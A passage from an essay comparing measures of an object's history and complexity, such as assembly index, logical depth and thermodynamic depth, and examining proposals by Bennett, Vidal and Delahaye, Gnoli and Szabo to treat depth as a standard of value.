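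Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant*, argue that the size of the molecules accounts for the whole result and that the experiment did not control for it. The index does depend on size. Marshall and colleagues calculated it for 2.5 million known compounds and found that mass tightly limits the index of molecules lighter than about 250 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one dalton). They therefore mainly examined fragments of molecules between 300 and 500 daltons, where the index varies more freely. This should weaken the effect of size but does not eliminate it. Comparing living and non-living samples at matched masses would be more convincing.

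In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) go beyond counting peaks and use machine learning to infer the index from the spectra of molecules with unknown structures. They note that careful calibration and standard instrument settings would make the predictions more reliable.

### The threshold theorem

Cronin and Walker have tried to prove that some such threshold must exist. Their argument begins with N_T objects that spread out over a branching tree of possibilities. At each point on the tree, the material divides into 1 + b equal shares. One share stays where it is, and the other b shares move on to b different new objects. After d steps, the expected number of copies of any one object is

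n(d) = N_T / (1 + b)^(d+1).

If an instrument needs at least M copies to detect an object, the highest index it should find without selection is

a_M = ⌊ ln(N_T / M) / ln(1 + b) ⌋ − 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A real process may take more steps than an object's index but can never take fewer, so a limit on steps is also a limit on the index.

For example, with 10^23 molecules (roughly a sixth of a mole), a detection limit of 10^4 copies and a branching factor of 10, the ratio N_T / M is 10^19, and its natural logarithm is about 43.7. Dividing by ln 11, about 2.40, gives 18.2. Rounding down and subtracting 1 gives a threshold of 17. As a check, the first equation gives about 18,000 copies of each object after 17 steps and about 1,600 after 18, so the count falls below the detection limit at step 18.

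The threshold rises slowly with the amount of material because of the logarithms in the formula. Using a branching factor of 12, Cronin and Walker estimate that, without selection, even a sample with as many molecules as the observable universe has atoms would contain no object with an index above about 71. But they chose 12 because it reproduces a limit of about 13 observed in laboratory samples, so the formula extends that limit to larger samples rather than predicting it independently.

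The most important assumption is that the material divides equally among all branches. Chemical reactions rarely do this, because some products form far more readily than others. If half of the material stays unchanged at every step and the other half turns into a single favoured product, the effect is the same as setting b to 1. In the example above, this raises the threshold from 17 to 62.

Marshall and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had already examined a milder version of this problem. They generated three million random trees in which the likelihoods of different reactions varied over four orders of magnitude. Even along the most likely path, a molecule with an assembly index between 15 and 20 had only about one chance in 10^23 of forming. Random preferences therefore leave the threshold roughly where it was. The threshold is at greater risk if the laws of chemistry consistently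 favor the same product.

Cronin and Walker use the word "selection" so broadly that they can reply that a consistent preference is a form of it. This saves the theorem but weakens the conclusion that people want to draw from it. An object above the threshold would then be evidence only that something favoured it, which could be a living cell or the ordinary physics of bonding.

The model also gives each branch its own object, although many routes can lead to the same molecule and add to its copy number. The number of branches probably grows as molecules get larger, which would have the opposite effect and lower the threshold. Cronin and Walker expect this growth to make their estimates too high, but the theorem does not establish which effect is larger.

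### Complicated minerals

Minerals are a good place to look for a consistent chemical preference. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) calculated the assembly index of clusters of strongly bonded atoms inside minerals. They chose clusters that probably form in water before the crystal grows around them. They excluded whole crystals because assembly theory applies only to separate, countable objects.

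Most of these clusters have a low index because they are repetitive. One in the mineral tourmaline has more than a hundred bonds between metal or silicon atoms and oxygen, but its index is only 11. The shortest route builds a third of the cluster, then joins three copies of that third in two steps. The most complicated clusters, in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, each have an index of 18.

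These figures come from an exact method, but the threshold of 15 came from an approximate one, the split-branch method, which usually gives a result one or two steps too high. The two clusters score 20 and 21 by that method. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the equivalent threshold for exact indices is probably 13 or 14. No living thing made either cluster, yet both score well above the threshold by either method.

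*Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Walker's group, replies that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules of the kind in the 2021 experiment. Minerals have different parts and rules for joining them, so they need their own threshold. It also points out that crystallographers average over an entire crystal, so they do not measure the index and copy number of its individual repeating units.

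The point about measurement is fair, since nobody has put these clusters through the 2021 procedure. But the clusters that Hazen and colleagues chose are not simply repeating units of a crystal. If they first float freely in water, a suitable instrument could in principle count them. The other part of the reply is a problem because, if each material gets its own threshold and researchers set it by how complicated the non-living examples are, a counterexample can only move the threshold. Siebert and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether one threshold holds for all materials. For now, the number 15 is a useful observation about organic chemistry, not a general boundary between things with and without a history of selection.

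### Where the index and depth disagree

The assembly index and logical depth can rank the same objects very differently. The table compares three strings of a million bits each, with 0 and 1 as the basic parts.

| String | Assembly index | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 to 25 | Low |
| Coin tosses | Almost certainly above 30,000 | Low |
| Output of Bennett's diagonal algorithm | Above 17,000 | Enormous |

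The string of a million zeros has a low assembly index because each join can double the string's length. Nineteen doublings give 524,288 zeros, so a million zeros need at least 20 joins, and 25 are enough if pieces made along the way are reused.

The figure for coin tosses comes from a counting argument. Each join in a route combines two pieces from a pool of at most about 30,000, so there are fewer than 2^900,000 routes with 30,000 joins. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, so only a tiny fraction of them can have a route that short. A fast process can therefore produce an object with a high assembly index by tossing coins, but by the slow growth law it would almost never produce a deep one.

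If someone photocopies the coin tosses a thousand times, the copies are still shallow, but their assembly, A, becomes astronomically large. That makes sense if A is meant to detect that something has been making copies. But A would be a badly misleading measure of how much went into the original, and an agent that wanted to maximise it would have an obvious reason to make more copies.

A low index limits depth. A short route gives a short program that carries out the joins, and the program runs quickly because joining takes little computation. A string with such a program can't be deep at any significance level larger than the program's length in bits. The diagonal string must therefore have a high index. Because it is deep, it has no fast program shorter than about half a million bits, and a route of 17,000 joins would provide one.

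However, the index does not distinguish deep strings from random ones. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, discuss a chain molecule whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can compute those digits, but the molecule's index is about the same as that of a random chain of equal length. Kempes and colleagues regard this as a strength because there were no computers to run the program before life existed, so a short program would not have made the molecule any more likely to form.

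This is a good argument about the origin of life, but it does not apply to manuscripts. A person can calculate the digits of e and write them down, so a short program may well be part of the best explanation of a page of those digits. Once people and computers exist, logical depth reflects possible histories that the assembly index leaves out.

The two measures also differ in how large they can get. A string of n characters never needs more than n − 1 joins, so a string of ten thousand bits has an assembly index below ten thousand. Depth has no such limit, so a small object with a very long past could be extremely deep but have a modest index.

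### The shortest route and the real one

The assembly index measures the length of the shortest route to building an object, not how the object was actually made. Sharma and colleagues use the shortest route because the full history is usually unknown, and they call this a conservative choice. Cronin and Walker state that the index is independent of an object's formation history. If one laboratory makes a molecule in five stages and another makes it in fifty, both products have the same index.

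The shortest route may not be possible in practice. Vimal, Parzych and colleagues (2025), in *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices*, explain that the intermediate pieces must obey the limits on how many bonds an atom can form, but chemists need not be able to make them. Anthracene, a molecule of three fused carbon rings, has an index of 6, although some of the pieces on its shortest route might never exist by themselves. Abrahão and colleagues also object that real construction often happens in many places at once, not as a single sequence of joins.

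Bennett's logical depth has a similar limitation, because it measures the running time of the most plausible explanation, not the time that actually passed. But it at least takes account of how plausible each explanation is, whereas the assembly index treats the shortest route as a lower limit, whether or not anything would be likely to follow it.

### Is the index a form of compression?

The sharpest dispute about assembly theory is whether it contains anything new. Abrahão and colleagues say that the assembly index is a form of data compression in the Lempel–Ziv family, which includes the methods behind ZIP files. These methods store each repeated block once and then refer back to it, much as the route to BANANA uses NA twice. Abrahão and colleagues note that BANANA is a standard example for teaching compression.

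In their view, a high index simply means that an object is hard to compress, so the index is a rough estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. They also argue that for long random strings the index converges on Shannon entropy, the average amount of information per character. If so, it has the same problem as those measures, which score television static higher than a page of a novel.

In a paper first posted as a preprint in 2024, Kempes and colleagues answer with pairs of strings that have the same assembly index but different scores under a standard compression method, and other pairs that have the same score but different indices. They add that compression and the assembly index can't be the same calculation, because common compression programs run quickly and finding the index is a much harder problem. Ozelim and colleagues reply that differences on particular short strings don't matter if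 the measures converge on long ones. They also report a correlation of 0.874 between the index and a Lempel–Ziv method for molecules, and say that ordinary compression separates organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index does.

A short proof settles part of the argument. Masierak (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index*, compares the index of a string with its smallest grammar. A grammar here is a list of rules, each of which builds a new block from two existing ones, and together the rules produce exactly one string. The string 01010, for example, has three rules:

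- R1 = 0 + 1, which gives 01
- R2 = R1 + 0, which gives 010
- R3 = R2 + R1, which gives 01010

These rules are also the joins of a shortest assembly route. Every route corresponds to a grammar with the same number of steps, and vice versa, so the assembly index of a string equals the size of its smallest grammar. Computer scientists have long studied small grammars as a way to compress text. For strings, then, the critics are right that the index belongs to the theory of compression, as are the defenders who say it differs from what a ZIP program calculates.

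The same result shows how hard the index is to compute. Deciding whether a string has a route of at most k joins is a problem in the class NP, because a computer can quickly check any proposed route. Earlier work had proved that the matching problem for grammars is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The index problem is therefore NP-complete too. Kempes and colleagues had already published a proof of this, but Masierak reports that another researcher disputed it because it allowed only a fixed set of joins. The new proof has no such restriction. It also implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can always get as close to the true index as one likes.

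Trying every route will still always find the assembly index, given enough time, whereas no algorithm can compute logical depth for every string. Exact calculation is now fast for moderately sized molecules. Vimal and colleagues calculated exact indices for 55 natural products in 13 seconds, a task that took an earlier program almost an hour and a half. A scanned page of a million dots would be far beyond any exact method, but Siebert and colleagues show that fast grammar programs can find upper and lower limits on the index for larger objects.

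Siebert and colleagues openly use the link with grammars, but they maintain that it misses the purpose of the index, which is to measure how few physical operations could build an object rather than how briefly it can be described. The operations must suit the material, such as forming bonds for molecules. This distinction is somewhat persuasive in chemistry, where laboratory instruments respond to the same repeated structures that the index counts. It is weakened because the pieces on the shortest route don't have to be ones that chemistry can produce.

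For a manuscript, it is unclear what the physical operations would be. Sharma and colleagues hope to extend the theory to images and languages, and acknowledge that each new kind of object needs joining steps with a clear physical meaning. The parts of a page could be its letters, its pen strokes, or the dots of a scan, and each choice would give a different index. None would match how the author worked. Once a word is on the page, the index counts each repeat as a single join, but an author writing by hand has to form every letter again.

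## Which other measures count history, and which count only its traces?

Assembly index and logical depth are state-based measures, which depend only on what an object is like now. A page therefore has the same assembly index and the same logical depth however its author wrote it. A history-based measure depends on the process that actually produced the object, so its value can differ between two objects that are now identical but were produced differently.

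Bennett used an igneous rock to illustrate the difference between thermodynamic depth and logical depth. After his talk on complexity in the universe, Wojciech Zurek asked him about thermodynamic depth, which Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels had proposed in 1988. Bennett answered that the rock's thermodynamic depth would be large, because its history involved so much dissipation, the loss of usable energy as heat. He said its logical depth would be small, because a short computation could reproduce the outcome of that long history.

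Dissipation is a natural sign of an eventful past to look for. In an earlier essay, *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, Bennett remarks that the flow of heat from the hot sun to the cold night sky has taken over one of the functions of God, since we now credit it with shaping matter into thunderstorms and people. But dissipation and logical depth often disagree, as these rough judgements suggest.

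| Object | Dissipation in its past | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igneous rock | Large | High, because its grains are irregular | Low |
| Plain aluminium ingot | Large | Low | Low |
| Genome | Small for one copy, vast for its whole ancestry | High | Probably high |
| Random string | Little | As high as possible | Low |

The ingot scores low when treated as a perfectly regular block of metal, which a short, fast program can describe. A maker's stamp or an unusual alloy could preserve evidence of an industrial civilisation and make the ingot deep, as Bennett argued about the pull-tab.

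### Thermodynamic depth

Lloyd and Pagels thought that an object's complexity should depend on the process that brought it into existence. They defined thermodynamic depth as the amount of information needed to identify the path that led to a state, for someone who already knows the state. In bits, for a state s,

D(s) = − Σ Pr(h | s) log₂ Pr(h | s), summed over all histories h that end in s.

Suppose a rock cooled in ten stages. At each stage a geologist distinguishes four equally likely conditions, and every combination leads to the same rock. There are 4^10, or 2^20, possible histories, so the rock's thermodynamic depth is 20 bits. If a laboratory furnace makes an identical rock on a fixed schedule, only one history is possible and the depth is zero.

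Thermodynamic depth therefore reflects history only through the kind of process an object came from. It does not depend on which of the million or so paths the natural rock took, because the definition averages over all possible histories, as Wiesner and Ladyman explain. This makes it a poor match for people who value Lincoln's pen, since they care about one particular past.

The main objection is that the result depends on how someone divides the past into states. If the geologist distinguishes eight conditions at each stage instead of four, the rock's depth rises to 30 bits, and if she treats them all as one, it falls to zero. Crutchfield and Shalizi, in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, point out that Lloyd and Pagels gave no rule for choosing the states. Occam's razor doesn't help, because the simplest description always puts everything in one state. Lloyd and Pagels concluded that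 salt crystals are shallow and that the self-assembly of proteins is deep, but Crutchfield and Shalizi argue that such results come from the states they selected, not from the definition.

Crutchfield and Shalizi also show that, when a process has stable statistics, each further step adds depth equal to the process's entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next step. A system that hops at random among three states therefore gains about 1.58 bits per step indefinitely, although Lloyd and Pagels wanted purely random processes to score zero. Crutchfield and Shalizi suggest treating two pasts as the same state whenever they give the same predictions about the future. This removes the arbitrary choice of states and makes depth grow as slowly as accurate prediction allows, but depth still grows at an entropy rate and so still tracks randomness.

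Wiesner and Ladyman also point out that the definition leaves open how long the histories should be. The starting point matters for the genome in the table, because a cell copies its DNA easily but the ancestry of that DNA goes back billions of years. The bibliography *Complexity Measures* quotes a less critical view from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who wrote in 1988 that the proposal was "not conspicuously vacuous" and deserved serious consideration.

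### Emergy and free energy

The ecologist Howard Odum developed emergy, which measures the available energy of one kind, usually sunlight, used up directly and indirectly in making something. Its unit is the solar emjoule. For the rock, the total includes heat from inside the Earth, which analysts convert into an equivalent amount of sunlight.

The emergy of aluminium can depend strongly on the metal's past. Smelting a kilogram takes roughly 50 million joules of electricity. If each joule of electricity took 200,000 joules of sunlight to generate, the electricity would contribute about 10^13 solar emjoules to the ingot. Remelting scrap takes about a twentieth as much energy, so an identical recycled ingot would need only about 5 × 10^11 solar emjoules.

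That comparison assigns the scrap no emergy. If analysts also count the emergy of the original smelting, the recycled ingot's total is slightly higher than the new ingot's. The ranking of two identical blocks of metal therefore depends on an accounting convention. Analysts often use an average figure for each type of product, which ignores the individual object's past. Waste also raises an ingot's emergy, because a badly run smelter uses more energy.

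In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) propose a related measure, the free energy (energy available to do work) that a process uses up. They suggest it as a supplement to the assembly index, which counts the steps in making a molecule but not the energy each step requires. Measuring free energy has the same problem with waste. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a modern transistor dissipates about 10^−16 joules in an irreversible operation, roughly 20,000 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. A more efficient computer could print the same page using far less free energy.

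A deep object could even come from a process that dissipates almost nothing, the reverse of the igneous rock. In principle, only erasing information must dissipate energy. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that correcting errors over t steps, each with a small probability ε of going wrong, uses about t × ε × log(1/ε) bits of fresh memory. For a string that takes 10^15 steps to compute, with an error rate of one in 10^15, that is only about 50 bits. No existing computer comes close to this limit, but it shows that neither depth nor dissipation can stand in for the other.

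### Sophistication and computational depth

Moshe Koppel's sophistication is a state-based measure. It divides a nearly shortest description of a string into a rule and the data that picks out that string from all the strings that fit the rule. Sophistication is the length of the rule in bits. For a million coin tosses, the rule is "any string of a million bits" and almost all of the description is data, so the sophistication is low. It is also low for a million zeros, because the rule that produces them is short.

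Koppel saw a connection with logical depth. In a passage that Vereshchagin and Shen quote, he calls it reasonable to assume that an object was generated by its most concise description, so that depth measures how evolved the object is. He needs this assumption to infer something about the object's past from the string, and it can be false of any particular object.

Depth and sophistication are formally linked through the match mentioned earlier: a string's depth curve matches the curve for how well simple models fit it, which sophistication also traces. The curves match when time is measured on the coarse busy beaver scale. This scale uses B(i), the largest whole number that a program of at most i bits can print. As i rises, B(i) eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate.

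One half of the proof starts with a rule of i bits that allows 2^j strings. A computer given the rule can list those strings and search until it finds a program of about i + j bits for each. The rule and a few extra bits determine how many steps the search takes, so that number is at most about B(i).

For the other half, suppose that a program of i + j bits outputs the string within B(i) steps. No algorithm computes B(i) for every i, but a computer can keep raising its estimate, at most about 2^i times. Each new estimate adds a batch of strings whose programs are short and fast enough to qualify. If large batches are split so that none has more than 2^j members, the batch that contains the string can serve as the rule, because its position in the sequence takes about i bits to state.

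The same result makes sophistication nearly useless for comparing physical objects. A fairly short program can print a number larger than the number of steps in any realistic simulation of the Earth's past. Every physical history therefore falls near the bottom of the busy beaver scale, and a rock and a genome would both have very low sophistication for their size. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that highly sophisticated strings exist, but they regard whether any occur in the real world as a philosophical question.

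Computational depth, which Luís Antunes and other computer scientists proposed, is more sensitive to ordinary lengths of time. Logical depth fixes how many extra bits a program may have and measures how fast it can then run. Computational depth instead fixes a time limit and measures how many extra bits a program needs to meet it:

computational depth = K^t(x) − K(x),

where K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Take the million-bit string with three programs from the earlier table. With a limit of 10^12 steps, the 400-bit program is too slow and the 450-bit one is fast enough, so the computational depth is 50 bits. With a limit of 10^7, only the print program is fast enough, and the depth is 999,700 bits.

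Computational depth is measured in bits, but someone has to choose the time limit, and K(x) is uncomputable. It is also state-based, since it uses the same programs as logical depth.

### Effective complexity

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd designed effective complexity to measure an object's regularities without counting its randomness. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines it precisely. The paper treats an explanation of a string as an ensemble, a probability distribution over strings. A good ensemble must make the string a typical outcome, and the ensemble's entropy plus the length of its description must be little more than the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The string's effective complexity is the length of the shortest description of any good ensemble.

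A million coin tosses are typical of the ensemble of all million-bit strings, and describing that ensemble takes only about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead. Ay and colleagues prove that all random strings have low effective complexity, but some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

They also prove that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain low threshold must be astronomically deep. This is because a string that a nearly shortest program outputs quickly belongs to the ensemble of all outputs that programs of about that length produce within the same time. That ensemble is easy to describe, so the string's effective complexity must be low. The theorem applies to strings that meet a technical condition, as most random strings do, and it needs a definition of effective complexity that allows a slightly longer total description. A string below the threshold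 may be shallow or deep.

This is a problem for real objects, such as a genome whose Kolmogorov complexity is a billion bits. By the theorem, if its effective complexity were more than a few dozen bits plus a fixed overhead, computing the genome from a nearly shortest program would take more than 2^1,000,000,000 steps. Any realistic simulation of its evolution would take far fewer, so its effective complexity must be tiny.

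Gell-Mann and Lloyd could raise an object's effective complexity by letting a scientist require that a good ensemble reproduce the features she considers important. Ay and colleagues give the example of a physicist who accepts only theories that explain why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. But they show that, for suitable requirements, the threshold rises only by the length of the requirements' description. A genome's effective complexity could then exceed the fixed overhead by no more than the information in the scientist's list of requirements. The main objection to effective complexity is that it depends on what someone decides to count as a regularity, and for physical objects that decision may account for nearly all of its value.

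The requirements can also include what the scientist already knows about how the object formed, such as the temperature of a gas. A rock from a volcano and an identical one from a furnace could then have different values. This version of effective complexity can therefore depend on an object's history, but only if the scientist includes that history in the requirements.

### Parallel time and causal depth

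In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Machta keeps Bennett's idea that computation can measure history but counts parallel steps instead of serial ones. A system's depth is the fewest steps in which an idealised parallel computer, with many processors sharing one memory, can generate a typical state of the system.

Machta considers a hurricane and a spiral galaxy about equally complex, although the hurricane forms in days and the galaxy in hundreds of millions of years. The galaxy takes longer largely because it is so big and no signal can cross it faster than light. The idealised computer has no such delay, because any two of its processors can communicate in a couple of steps. Size also adds little to the measure, as with the trees growing side by side in the earlier example. By this standard, a boulder has about as much history as a pebble from the same lava flow.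 Machta suggests that living things may account for most of the solar system's depth, even though they make up almost none of its matter.

Parallel depth is state-based, because the best algorithm may use shortcuts that the natural process did not. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) describes it as close to logical depth but not to thermodynamic depth, which measures entropy instead of computation. Parallel depth, like logical depth, is uncomputable, since we generally can't rule out a faster algorithm.

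For a collector, the bigger problem is that parallel depth describes a probability distribution, not a single object. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (Okamoto 2016) defends this approach, arguing that every observation contains noise and that the complexity belongs to the source. On this view, to compare a line of Shakespeare with a chimpanzee's typing, one should compare the range of lines each might have produced. This makes sense for a scientist studying hurricanes, but a collector wants the one manuscript the author actually wrote.

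*Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026) also argues against relying on serial running time. It disputes the claim that logical depth measures proper time, the time a clock records as it travels between two events. Logical depth is a minimum, the running time of the fastest program that qualifies. In relativity, the natural path between two events is the one with the most proper time, which is why a twin who stays at home ages more than one who travels. A minimum over programs therefore can't represent this maximum.

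The paper's alternative is causal depth, the number of events in the longest chain in which each event depends on the one before. Suppose an author writes a 300-page book in which each page depends on the one before. If we count each page as one event, the writing has a causal depth of 300. If 300 scribes then copy one page each at the same time, they copy as many pages as the author wrote but add only one event to the chain. The process behind the copy has a causal depth of 301, so more causal depth does not mean that an object is closer to its author.

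*Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* also defines the causal depth of a state as the smallest causal depth of any admissible process that could have produced it. This second quantity depends on the state rather than its actual history, so it gives only a lower limit on the length of the real chain. The paper doesn't settle which processes are admissible or offer a practical way to estimate the limit. It still recommends logical depth for distinguishing organisation from randomness. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured the difference between an object's actual causal depth and the least it could have had.

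## Who has proposed such a measure as a standard of value?

Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of value from the start. In his 1988 paper he asked what makes a message worth having, if not its information content. His main example was an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a hundred years. Anyone with the equations of motion and the starting positions can calculate the whole table, so it contains no more information than those equations and positions. People still want the table because it saves them the calculation.

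For the moon and seven planets, such a table has about 292,000 entries. At 60 bits each, they take up about 17.5 million bits, but a far shorter program could generate them. Most of the table is therefore redundant, though less obviously so than a string of zeros. Bennett called this buried redundancy: the parts of a message that the receiver could have worked out alone, but only with considerable effort. On his account, the value of a message is the amount of work its originator plausibly did that its receiver need not repeat.

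This is instrumental value. An astronomer who already owns the table gains nothing from a second copy. Once a computer could produce the positions in seconds, the table was worth less to its owner, although its logical depth had not changed. Buried redundancy also leaves out much of what collectors want, because it consists of things that someone could in principle work out, and no calculation could produce a page that the author had touched.

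An argument for final value needs the further premise that evidence of past work matters even when nobody will ever use the result. The ephemeris doesn't support that premise, because nobody would print planetary tables if there were no astronomers or sailors to use them.

Bennett came closer to proposing a standard of final value in his 2013 talk, where he suggested that a good deed might be one that increases the complexity of the universe by building something hard to replace. This would give value to books, genomes, species, human cultures, and thoughts and emotions, considered as patterns of atoms in people's brains. It would also explain why destroying the last copy of a good book is especially bad.

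Bennett also raised difficulties. A nuclear weapon is complex but not good, so he proposed averaging over an object's consequences. The consequences at Hiroshima included the loss of private thoughts, relationships and artefacts that nobody could recover, even in principle, from the rubble or the survivors' memories. A second difficulty is that many happy people ought to be worth more than one, whereas many copies of a book are worth scarcely more than one copy. Bennett answered that people's experiences hardly overlap. This answer makes the value of a second person depend on how different that person is from the first. When an audience member asked whether the same was true of trees, he guessed that individuality fades away somewhere between humans and bacteria. He ended by doubting that a mathematical ethics would appeal to many people.

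### An ethics for any agent

Vidal and Delahaye make the fullest proposal of this kind in *Universal Ethics*. They treat organised complexity, measured by logical depth, as an intrinsic value, and derive three imperatives: to preserve it, to augment it, and to promote whatever preserves and augments it. The third applies recursively. A mathematician who proves a theorem creates depth, a book protects the theorem, a library protects the book, and a government that collects taxes for libraries protects the library. A library's alarm system can therefore be valuable even though it has little logical depth itself.

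Vidal and Delahaye use "universal" to mean that any agent capable of valuing things could apply their ethics, including a robot, a software agent or an extraterrestrial. They remark that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would probably make no sense to a being in another galaxy. A mathematician from that galaxy could understand depth, since its definition doesn't mention human interests, but understanding a quantity is no reason to want more of it. Vidal and Delahaye argue that their ethics assigns value to many things that humans already value, such as endangered species and works of art. This is some evidence about humans, but very little about agents with other origins.

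Vidal and Delahaye value depth for a reason close to Bennett's. They hold that an object has more value the harder it would be to rebuild, and one of their examples suggests that depth matters to them only because of this difficulty. Nineteenth-century mathematicians compiled and published large tables of prime numbers. Vidal and Delahaye think it made sense to keep such tables then and makes sense to delete them now, because computers regenerate primes so quickly. Yet the tables are exactly as deep as they were. If depth had value for its own sake, a faster computer would not make a table less valuable, although a shortage of storage might still justify deleting it.

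They add that function can be preserved as well as structure, that the loss of Galileo's telescope design is limited because we have better telescopes, and that nobody misses computers built from vacuum tubes. Museums that look after such machines evidently disagree, and a measure of history was supposed to reflect what those museums value.

### Two copies of one book and one of another

An agent that wants more depth needs a way to add it up across objects. Vidal and Delahaye divide the world into components and list five possible goals:

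- **Global:** maximise the depth of all the components taken together as one object.
- **Additive:** maximise the sum of their separate depths.
- **Egalitarian:** maximise the depth of the shallowest component.
- **Elitist:** maximise the depth of the deepest component.
- **Nashian:** maximise the product of the depths, a compromise that economists use when dividing resources.

A hypothetical library has three shelves with one book on each. Two of the books are identical copies of A, which has a depth of 10 units, and the third is B, which has a depth of 6. If A and B have no work in common and the computer is serial, computing both takes 16 units. An empty shelf has a depth of roughly zero.

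| Goal | A, A and B | One A destroyed | B destroyed | B replaced by a third A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Additive | 26 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| Egalitarian | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Elitist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nashian | 600 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the last column, the librarian pulps the only copy of B and prints another A. This is an improvement under three of the five goals, makes no difference under the elitist goal, and is a loss only under the global goal. On a parallel computer, it may not be a loss even under the global goal, because computing A and B side by side takes 10 units, no longer than computing A alone.

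Vidal and Delahaye don't choose between the goals. They say there are arguments for each and that any theory of value, including one based on happiness, faces the same choice. This is true of happiness, where the choice is between the total and the average. But they also say that losing one of a hundred copies of a book is less grave than losing the last copy, and that the last members of a species deserve special care. These judgements follow directly from the global goal, whereas under the additive goal alone, the hundredth copy counts as much as the first.

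The additive total also depends on how someone divides the library into components. If all three books count as one component, the sum falls from 26 to 16, though nothing in the library has changed.

They do not conclude that spare copies are worthless. Readers with access to a copy can build on the work, which serves the third imperative, and computer systems often store data several times to reach it faster. These are reasons to value copies as means, but not to prefer an original to a duplicate.

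### Would depth rank people?

Vidal and Delahaye admit that strictly applying their ethics seems to make a genius more valuable than an average person. But they say that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would cause serious social and political difficulties. Equal rights therefore seem to them the solution most compatible with democracy and "global social efficiency".

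An ethics meant for extraterrestrials can't rest on what people generally assume, because that is a fact about human beings. The appeal to efficiency fits the theory better, since the third imperative favours institutions that help create depth. But it makes equality depend on how well equal societies perform. Vidal and Delahaye accept this when they discuss politics. They write that we should prefer totalitarian societies if they proved better at preserving and creating complexity, although they believe democracies do better.

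Efficiency also supports equal rights rather than equal value. Suppose a lifeboat has one place left and nobody will ever learn who got it. No institution would be affected, so the theory would still imply that the deeper person should get the place. That might well be the older person, since a child has had less time to accumulate experience.

There may be a better defence, which Vidal and Delahaye do not use. They leave open whether a person's history begins at birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe. If it begins at the origin of life, people share nearly all of it, and their depths are almost equal. But Bennett's pull-tab from a beer can also contains evidence of most of that history, so a person would be worth little more than the pull-tab. The global goal avoids this by counting the shared past only once, but each person then adds only what is unique to them, which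 could vary a great deal. Depth therefore seems to make people equal only when it hardly distinguishes them from objects like the pull-tab. The retreat to equal worth is sensible, but it comes from a belief in equality that Vidal and Delahaye already held.

A related problem concerns killing, which *Universal Ethics* condemns for destroying a complex structure. But Delahaye and Vidal (2016) had accepted in *Organized Complexity* that a body is almost as deep just after death as just before, because it has the same past. If killing is wrong because depth is lost, most of the wrong happens later, as the body decays. Delahaye and Vidal could appeal to the depth that the victim would have created, but this also differs between people and would give little protection to the dying.

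### Ranking kinds of information

Gnoli (2015), in *The value added of organized information*, uses depth to repair the information ethics of the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi holds that every informational entity has intrinsic value and a right to persist and flourish. He calls the corresponding evil entropy, which includes any destruction or corruption of such entities. Since everything contains information, Gnoli asks whether everything has the same value. In Floridi's view, the different kinds of information "cannot be seriously quantified".

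Gnoli ranks things by depth, in ascending levels of matter, life, mind, society and cultural heritage. Each level builds on the ones below, so monuments are much more valuable than molecules, though molecules have value too. Deeper things are also more fragile, since a monument is lost if its stone is destroyed, but the stone can survive the monument's ruin. According to *The value added of organized information*, the deepest things are especially valuable because nobody could recreate them without repeating their whole history. Gnoli's examples include the memories of a villager from the hills near Pavia who died in 2006, and he suggests that documents may be the deepest things of all.

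He told a conference of people who organise documents for a living that his argument would make their field central rather than ancillary. That doesn't make him wrong, but his ranking is too coarse to support the conclusion, since a shopping list is also a document and builds on all the same levels as a diary. The claim about repeating the whole path holds only for the last copy, and only if no good description survives, because a photocopier can recreate a diary in seconds.

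### Is depth a measure of cost?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo had already identified the main weakness in these arguments in the 1990s. He compares a California condor with a cow. The two are about equally deep, but a billion other cows have closely matching DNA, so losing one cow destroys far less that is both deep and unique. Replacing the last condor would cost vastly more than replacing the billionth cow, yet someone who wants a meal or a jacket is better off with the cow. Szabo concludes that depth objectively measures cost. He argues that calling a thing valuable because it was expensive is a mistake like Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that the value of goods comes from the labour needed to make them.

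Logical depth resembles Marx's theory of value in ignoring wasted work. Marx counted only the labour that a society needs to make a thing, so a slow weaver's cloth is worth no more than a quick one's. Depth ignores wasted steps because it measures the running time of the fastest program among those close to the shortest possible length. This is an advantage over emergy, which rises with waste. But neither theory can exclude work that is necessary to make something nobody has a reason to want. Bennett's diagonal algorithm, for example, outputs a string that is enormously deep but has no use or interest beyond the proof it appears in.

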